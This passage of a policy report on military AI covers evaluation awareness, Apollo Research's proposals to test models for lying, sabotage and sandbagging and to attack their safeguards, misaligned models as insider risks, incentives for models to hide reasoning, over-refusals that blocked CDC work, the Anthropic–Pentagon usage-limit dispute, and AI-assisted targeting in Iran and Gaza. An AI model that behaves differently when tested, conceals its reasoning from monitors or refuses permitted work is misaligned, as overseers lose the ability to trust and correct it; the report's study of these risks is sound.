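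Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, with a drop in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 27 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This shift does not necessarily reflect greater concern for civilians, because on average the models gave civilian deaths about the same relative weight as before and gave less to the chance of success and to public support.

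The added eight-word sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so the models may have treated it as an instruction to be humane, and the experiment does not show that they were deceiving anyone. Real evaluations are also seldom so blunt. But a tester who used that sentence would have recorded only about a third of the willingness that the same models showed without it.

How much this matters for a military user is uncertain. CNAS acknowledges that the worst misbehaviour has appeared in contrived experiments and that models have behaved better in actual use, but expects the risk to be higher in war, where conditions are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to disrupt the system. Developers train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need software that keeps secrets, helps to deceive an enemy and supports the use of force only when it is authorised.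 A vendor's test of harmlessness does little to show whether a model can tell authorised force from unauthorised force.

CNAS calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate and does not argue for stopping. It wants test environments that closely imitate real military systems, which the Pentagon is better placed to build than any vendor because it owns the real systems. It also suggests that agencies doing sensitive work buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. This would help with faults specific to one model, but less with faults that both models learned from similar training data.

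One of its warnings concerns procurement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes find plans to cheat there. If the government rejected every model whose reasoning looked bad, developers would have an incentive to train models to hide it. Testers should therefore investigate such reasoning but judge the model mainly by what it does.

### Apollo Research's tests for reliability and control

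Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, has proposed a way to add such tests to the Pentagon's existing procedures. Its paper, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), starts from two principles that the Pentagon already accepts. A "reliable" system dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behaviour. A "governable" system is one that its operators can disengage or switch off if it behaves in unintended ways.

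To assess reliability, testers would check whether a model lies, sabotages a task, games a measure of success or deliberately does badly on a test. To assess governability, they would also assume the model is working against its operators and try to defeat the safeguards around it. Pistillo and Stix accept that no test can prove a model reliable. They compare their approach to a background check, which looks for reasons not to trust someone.

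The tests would begin in a controlled setting. Real users would then try the model on unclassified, low-stakes work, and its access would grow as it performed well. If it did something worrying, it would go back to the controlled setting. Officials would write down the results they expect in advance and compare them with the actual results. Recording expectations first is especially valuable under time pressure, because people who have promised a delivery date can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing score.

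Pistillo and Stix also suggest a way to start without waiting for new rules. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed flexible prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It could write the tests into agreements like these and award a production contract only to a company whose model passes. The vendor would then have a financial reason to cooperate. But the officials who want the model quickly may also negotiate the contract.

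These proposals are hard to reconcile with a 30-day target, because expanding access gradually takes time and a new model may arrive before the expansion is finished. They also focus on deliberate misbehaviour, but an error in the officer's list is more likely to come from the model misreading a report, so she would need ordinary accuracy tests as well.

### Models as an insider risk

Apollo researchers and a co-author from the AI Policy Network went further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), arguing that the government should treat AI models in sensitive jobs somewhat as it treats employees with security clearances. An insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access will harm national security, intentionally or not. Models now have such access. They run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and agents that staff create on GenAI.mil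 can work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data.

The government vets and monitors people who have this access, but most of its insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or to "personnel" and so may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously there, and limiting the harm it could do if testing and monitoring fail. They also recommend that the government define in advance what behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

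They acknowledge that misbehaviour in a laboratory need not occur in actual use. Their claim that the risk from a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person is overstated. The threat of prison deters some people but does not deter software. A fault in a popular model is present in every office that uses it, while a disloyal clerk works in only one. But an agency can record everything a model reads and writes, which it could never do with a clerk.

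Limiting a model's access makes practical sense even to someone who doubts that models will turn against their users. If the officer's model can read only the reports it needs and cannot send anything outside her headquarters, it can do less damage, whether the cause is misalignment, a planted instruction or a simple mistake. These limits would not make her list more accurate, but they hold up better than test results when the model is changed, because they are part of the network rather than the model.

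### Commercial or purpose-built models

Some critics would avoid commercial models for critical work. After the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four laboratories, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than models built for military purposes. She argued that the laboratories' models would probably not meet the usual defence standards for critical systems. She said independent assessment has long been a core requirement for such systems, partly because it guards against tampering at any stage of development.

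Her example was Grok, which began praising Adolf Hitler in 2025 after xAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model. The episode showed that a vendor can alter a model's behaviour after customers have come to depend on it. People noticed this change because the output was grotesque, but they might not have noticed one that made a model slightly more confident about the positions of air-defence units. The Pentagon could protect itself by keeping a tested version unchanged on its own network, although it would then have to accept an older model than Hegseth wants.

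The usual objection to purpose-built models is that they are weaker than commercial ones. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) notes that the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable commercial technology to stay ahead of its competitors. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They blame a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow procurement, and want partnerships with AI companies to be closer, like those they see in China.

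That argument concerns capability, but capability affects safety too, because a weaker language model will misread more reports. A classified model also has far fewer users and outside researchers looking for faults than a commercial one, so its faults may stay hidden for longer. Patriot shows that building a system for one military purpose does not make it safe. Neither Khlaaf nor Generous and colleagues compare the two kinds of model on the same military task, which a commander would need to choose between them.

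Whether a purpose-built model is the better choice probably depends on how narrow the task is. It has clear advantages for recognising one type of vehicle in drone video. Testers can collect images of that vehicle in most of the conditions that matter and measure how often the model is wrong. The model can be small enough to run on the drone when the radio link fails, and the enemy cannot buy a copy to practise against. An officer working with 400 intelligence reports needs a model with broad knowledge of language and the world, because nobody can list in advance everything that might appear in them, and few organisations outside the large AI companies can build such a model.

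A military language model is often a commercial one with further training. Pistillo and Stix note that the 2025 agreements provide for custom versions, including some that the companies train further on the Pentagon's data. This training may teach a model the abbreviations in the officer's reports, but it can also change how readily the model guesses or follows a planted instruction. The vendor's published results come from the model before that training, so somebody has to rerun the tests on the version the officer will use.

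## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use limits

A laboratory that thinks its model is unfit for a task can forbid that task in its usage policy. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon contained two such prohibitions, which led to a public dispute and two lawsuits in 2026. Documents from the lawsuits show how much protection a supplier's terms can give in war.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

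Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic let the Pentagon use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not object at first. While both limits were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

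That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the Barrier Removal Board. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

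Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to buy while the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

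At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The morning after the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "we are very close here".

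### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had invoked two laws. One protects the defence supply chain. The other, a 2018 law, applies across federal procurement and sends some challenges straight to an appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

In California, Lin suspended the designation under the defence law on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's bans. On 27 August she ruled that all three were unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them publicly and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, because the definition concerns sabotage and hidden subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had disagreed openly about a contract.

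The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, which bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

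On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

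The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts for now, but the wider bans are not in effect. Relations are better than one might expect from the lawsuits. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. That month, news outlets also reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

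Neither case will decide whether the two limits were a good safeguard. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not bring the limits back, because a buyer can avoid a supplier's usage policy by changing supplier.

### How the limits work on a classified network

A supplier can limit how its model is used through its contract, the model's refusals and its staff's access to the system. All three are weaker on a classified network than in ordinary commercial use.

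The contract still applies there, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see what Pentagon users typed, so it would have had to hear about a violation from somebody else. Michael said an Anthropic executive once questioned a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for the designation. If a supplier can learn of violations only by asking, and asking counts against it, the limit depends almost entirely on the customer's good faith. A written prohibition is still useful, because it gives a junior officer or a military lawyer grounds to object.

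Developers train refusals into a model, so they apply wherever the model is used. But a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. A request to find armoured vehicles in a video may look the same whether an analyst will check the result or a weapon will act on it. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lawfare reported that the government told Lin's court that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. That is a reasonable worry about any model, but the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found any tampering.

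The commercial version of Claude also runs alongside software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, this software only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon could presumably use them to look for misuse by its own staff, which would be a better check than a contract term that nobody monitors.

Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, its staff cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model stays the same until the Pentagon approves a replacement. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The lack of access undermines both sides' positions, because Anthropic could neither have sabotaged an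 operation under way, as Michael had feared, nor have stopped a forbidden use.

### Who should decide what a model is for

Anthropic's main argument about autonomous warfare was that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military expertise. Lin's ruling cites no error rates to support Anthropic's reliability claim, but the claim is plausible, since even Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, often guesses when it does not know a fact.

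Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance. It said that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could solve the problem of unintended collection but would make the legal problem worse. Congress is better placed than a software company to update the law, but until it does, a company may still decline to take part in such surveillance.

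The Pentagon answered that the choice was not Anthropic's. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and a supplier that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid its model's use in an unpopular war. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner".

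Michael said that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. That would be unworkable for a crew with a minute to stop a missile. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But offering exceptions may have made the policy look more like a veto than a flat prohibition would have.

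However, a use can be lawful even if no one has shown that the model does it well. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude, but the Pentagon had no agreed method for testing generative AI. Anthropic's limit therefore covered a real but narrow gap. It apparently did not stop commanders from using Claude to rank targets for people to approve, as they did in the Iran campaign.

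### Whether a supplier's power to withdraw is a danger

The Pentagon also argued that it cannot rely in war on a tool its supplier may take away. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that once a military has built its work around one model, the mere possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power.

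The danger that a supplier will cut off the military's access to AI is real over months but small during a battle. A supplier can refuse to provide its next model, which matters because models go out of date quickly, but the copy already on the network keeps working. In 2026 the Pentagon, not Anthropic, ordered Claude removed within 180 days, while a war was under way. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition if the Pentagon preferred another vendor.

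Wei and Shu propose that armed forces make models interchangeable and keep the use limits, the logs and the final approval in software that the state controls. They have not tested the design and keep parts of it secret, so it is hard to judge whether it would work. But a limit in the Pentagon's own software could depend on who will act on an answer, and no supplier could withdraw it. However, the Pentagon could also switch the limit off when it is in a hurry. Replacing a model also takes work, because the new one will make different mistakes and need its own tests.

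### How both sides could be right

Kane and Chaudhry see a problem with leaving such policy decisions to private companies, but they also argue that the Pentagon weakens its claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use when it cannot properly test what it buys. These views are compatible. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was a substitute for a test that nobody had published. If the Pentagon had reliable error rates for Claude in a particular weapon, they would either show that the company was too cautious or give the Pentagon its own reason to keep the model out. Without them, it had to choose between trusting Anthropic, which had a reputation to protect, and trusting officials who were working to a deadline.

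Lin's ruling contains some evidence that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. An Anthropic executive said that the Pentagon and cloud companies try the model on prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with human responses, and the government did not dispute this. But tests on intelligence reports would not show whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

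The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, combined with distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If unpredictability is a security risk, it is a reason to test every supplier's models, including those of companies the Pentagon trusts.

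A contract could require the supplier to state which uses it had tested, what the results were, and which uses it considered unsafe, without giving it a veto. A named official could overrule the supplier's warning about a use, but only by giving reasons in writing. The Pentagon would still make the decision, and investigators could later find out who had made it.

### What other suppliers accepted

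On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. This is a good safeguard against a vendor's withdrawal, because those networks would still have frontier models if any one company left. But the Pentagon now has more models to evaluate without a matching increase in testing staff or facilities.

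Under Hegseth's January order, the newly cleared companies' contracts should all permit any lawful use. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. If the layer is software that can block requests, it could restrain users better than Anthropic's contract did, even if OpenAI's contract allows all lawful uses. Its value would depend on what it blocks and who can turn it off.

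Other suppliers now have little reason to ask for limits like Anthropic's, especially since a presidential memorandum in June ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose them. Kane and Chaudhry warn that this favours the vendors with the fewest constraints at a time when the Pentagon cannot verify what any of them deliver. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, makes the broader complaint that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

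That uncertainty could make military AI less safe, because a developer often learns of its model's faults before its customers do. Companies can still report these faults privately, and Lin noted that the private talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon stayed respectful. But a private warning is easy to ignore, as Hawley found with Patriot.

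## AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic passed, and American commanders still used Claude in it. The air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, carried out about 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Its opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The main safeguard was that people reviewed what the software proposed. Israel's army reportedly relied on the same safeguard in Gaza, with far less time for each decision.

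### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces. The project first used AI to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of how the system works.

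Maven first gathers data, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, and puts it all on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which later ran the Iran war, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models then search the imagery for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.

Language models in this software answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Once a user selects a target, another part of the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

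People therefore have at least two chances to stop a mistake, when they check the label and when they order the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. This manual transfer was slow and probably caused errors, but each handover also gave another person a chance to notice something odd.

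Accounts differ on what Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Washington Post, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

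These accounts are compatible if the vision models found the objects and Claude sorted and summarised them. Which model did which task matters for safety because the two kinds of model fail in different ways. A vision model might label a bus as a missile launcher. A language model might misread a report and give a convincing reason to strike the wrong building. A reviewer would have to check the image to catch the first mistake and the original report to catch the second.

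### The last public accuracy test

The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In the same article, a Ukrainian interviewee said automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

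The test measured how often Maven recognised objects, before anyone had checked its labels or chosen a target, so these figures do not mean that 40% of the strikes in Iran hit the wrong thing. The published figures also combine errors with very different consequences, such as overlooking a tank, which loses an army an opportunity, and mistaking a civilian truck for a tank, which may kill the driver.

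The human score is not always the right comparison, because for much satellite imagery the alternative to Maven is that nobody looks at it. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. A model that is right 60% of the time would be a poor basis for deciding what to bomb, but it can be very useful for deciding where an analyst should look.

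The software has changed since 2024, and CSIS writes that its performance has "improved dramatically" by all accounts. But CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure and reports gains only in speed and staffing. For example, an unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme knows how many of its identifications during the campaign were correct.

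### How much time reviewers had

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Stanley put the campaign's total at "13,000 targets in 38 days", an average of 342 a day. That is consistent with a CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor, that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The first 24 hours alone accounted for about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds.

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, long enough to look at recent images, search for signs of civilians and ask a lawyer about anything doubtful, then a thousand targets require 333 hours of reviewers' time. The table also covers two faster rates that Kane and Chaudhry report. Project Maven says it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

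| Rate | Average interval between targets | Reviewer-hours per day | People needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign average, 342 a day | 4 minutes | 114 | 10 |
| First day, 1,000 | 86 seconds | 333 | 28 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 1,667 | 139 |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 3.6 seconds | 8,000 | 667 |

The first day's pace did not by itself make careful review impossible, since a large headquarters can find 28 reviewers. But the staff savings that make Maven attractive also leave fewer people to review targets. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps ran its whole targeting cell with about 20 people. If all of them only reviewed targets for 12 hours, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and nobody would be left to do the cell's other work.

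Meeting the hourly goal, however, would take 333 reviewers working at once, so an army that met it with a small cell would no longer be reviewing targets in any useful sense.

The interval between strikes also does not measure how long analysts had to consider each target. Analysts build long target lists before a war, and they may have spent days on some of the sites that American forces hit on 28 February. Working in advance is the obvious way to combine speed with care, but conditions at a site can change after analysts finish reviewing it.

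### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a neighbouring pharmacy. Staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, down from the 168 officials first reported.

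The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and its building had once been part of it. By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States was responsible, The New York Times reported. Officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

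Later reports made the failure look less like an oversight. In July, CNN reported that military databases had contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. There had been repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, but analysts could not update everything in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

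Investigators also found that the people planning the strike missed an analyst's note about the school, and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays these findings from the Los Angeles Times.

The precaution in force at Minab therefore detected the right problem, but it failed because the people who needed targets quickly could set it aside. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they needed permission from anyone outside the chain of command planning the attack. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them. If they are accurate, the commanders' mistake was the reverse of automation bias, because they gave too little weight to a warning on a computer.

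### The investigation

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, and analysts finished them for Minab within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

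A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. That is reasonable if the aim is independence. But while American forces were still carrying out strikes, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the general's interviews had revealed, so other commanders could not learn from the interviews which mistakes to avoid.

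The agency's analysts may also have had reason for caution. A year earlier, one of their third-stage reviews had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The review angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. If analysts expect to be punished for unwelcome findings, their reviews are a weak check on targeting, with or without AI.

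The general submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the US official explained the further delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved many layers. Trump acknowledged that old intelligence might have been to blame but said he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

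On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because the software leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had reportedly told staff that the Minab report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to a partisan account of a Bloomberg story (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

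*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that after grave harm to civilians, the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and publicly account for what happened. Stopping all AI-assisted strikes in the middle of a war would be disruptive and might endanger troops. A narrower pause, covering only targets based on intelligence as old as that behind the harmful strike, would have addressed the known fault with much less disruption.

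### Whether AI contributed

Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's haste, wrote in August that the evidence so far pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than "a discrete AI error". That conclusion is provisional because the investigation was still secret in October. Amnesty International USA complained that the public had learned nothing more about whether AI had helped choose the target.

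Even if no model misidentified the school, AI may have made the mistake more likely by making it possible to strike so many places on the first day. Software can process old files much faster than analysts can update them. A headquarters that can plan 100 strikes a day will probably choose the targets it knows best, but one planning 1,000 will have to include targets it knows less well. However, the Minab base was an obvious military target, and a slower campaign might also have hit it on the first day. There is not enough public evidence to determine how much the pace mattered.

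Maven also failed to prevent the error, although CSIS presents it as a solution for databases that do not share data. It is unclear whether the analyst's note was in a system that Maven had access to. If it was not, connecting that system would be a fairly simple fix. If it was and nobody saw the note, the problem is harder, because adding more data sources would not help.

A basic date check might have done more than better AI. Software could keep a site off the strike list if nobody had confirmed its use within, say, the past 90 days. Only an officer who is not responsible for producing targets should be able to override the block. Rechecking 1,000 old files at 20 minutes each would take the same 28 people one day. They would still need recent pictures of every site, which may have been the real constraint.

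### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender listed people instead of objects. In 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers estimated that 10% of the markings were wrong. They said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man.

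The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. It said at the time that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to inspect the system or its records, so the figures rest on insiders' testimony.

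If the figures are right, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10% of 37,000. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. Gaza had roughly 1.1 million adults, so the system was wrong about only one civilian adult in 300. A system can therefore look accurate and still endanger thousands of people. Patriot had the same difficulty in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

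Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per entry, or 12,333 hours at 20 minutes per entry. Twenty-eight people working 12-hour shifts could finish the longer review in a little over five weeks, and the war lasted far longer than that. Any shortage of time therefore resulted partly from choices about staff and pace, although a list that changed every day would have added to the work.

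More time would also have helped less in Gaza than in Iran. An analyst who doubts that a building is a barracks can look for a playground in a satellite image. A reviewer can seldom see whether a man belongs to an armed group, and so needs intelligence about him that the software did not use. Without it, the reviewer might reach the same answer in 20 minutes as in 20 seconds.

### Experiments on automation bias

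Laboratory research suggests that people do defer to such software, though the best-known studies used simulations rather than working targeting cells. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people make targeting decisions with several kinds of automated aid, one that organised the information and others that recommended what to do. Reliable aids made people faster. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information.

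Maven both marks objects on a map and ranks the options for attacking them. The experiment implies that the ranking deserves more suspicion than the marking, and that users need to be able to see the original images and reports. But the experiment tested only 18 people, using software far simpler than Maven.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice when the decision feels grave. Participants saw ambiguous images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Participants had no military training, so trained analysts might resist bad advice better. The task was also designed to leave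 participants unsure, though analysts in a fast campaign are often unsure too.

How much people rely on AI seems to depend on their experience with it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). The participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some users more likely to trust AI too much.

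Together these studies suggest that better software may weaken human review. Hypothetically, a model could be wrong about 400 of 1,000 targets, and wary reviewers could catch 95% of the errors, leaving 20. An improved model might be wrong about only 50, but if its users have come to trust it and catch only half of the errors, 25 remain. The model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model and reviewer together have become safer.

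Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to measure how closely operators check an AI's output at the pace of a real campaign. In an exercise, testers could plant known errors among genuine recommendations and count how many the staff catch when given 20 minutes, five minutes or 90 seconds. The calculations above could then use evidence instead of a guess of 20 minutes.

### Whether AI can spare civilians

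Supporters of military AI reply that people were to blame for Minab and that software might have prevented it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that officials failed to notice subtle changes in satellite images of the site. Analysts also missed public information about the school or did not add it to the targeting database. Software can compare old and new images of thousands of sites without tiring, and search local websites for schools and clinics. The Decoder lists automated cross-checks among the proposed remedies. Palantir has also begun to emphasise protecting civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

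This is a strong argument for using AI to look for reasons not to strike, and a weaker one for using it to find more targets, which is mainly what the Pentagon has advertised. A false alarm from software that nominates targets can kill people, while a false alarm about a reason not to strike takes up some of an analyst's time.

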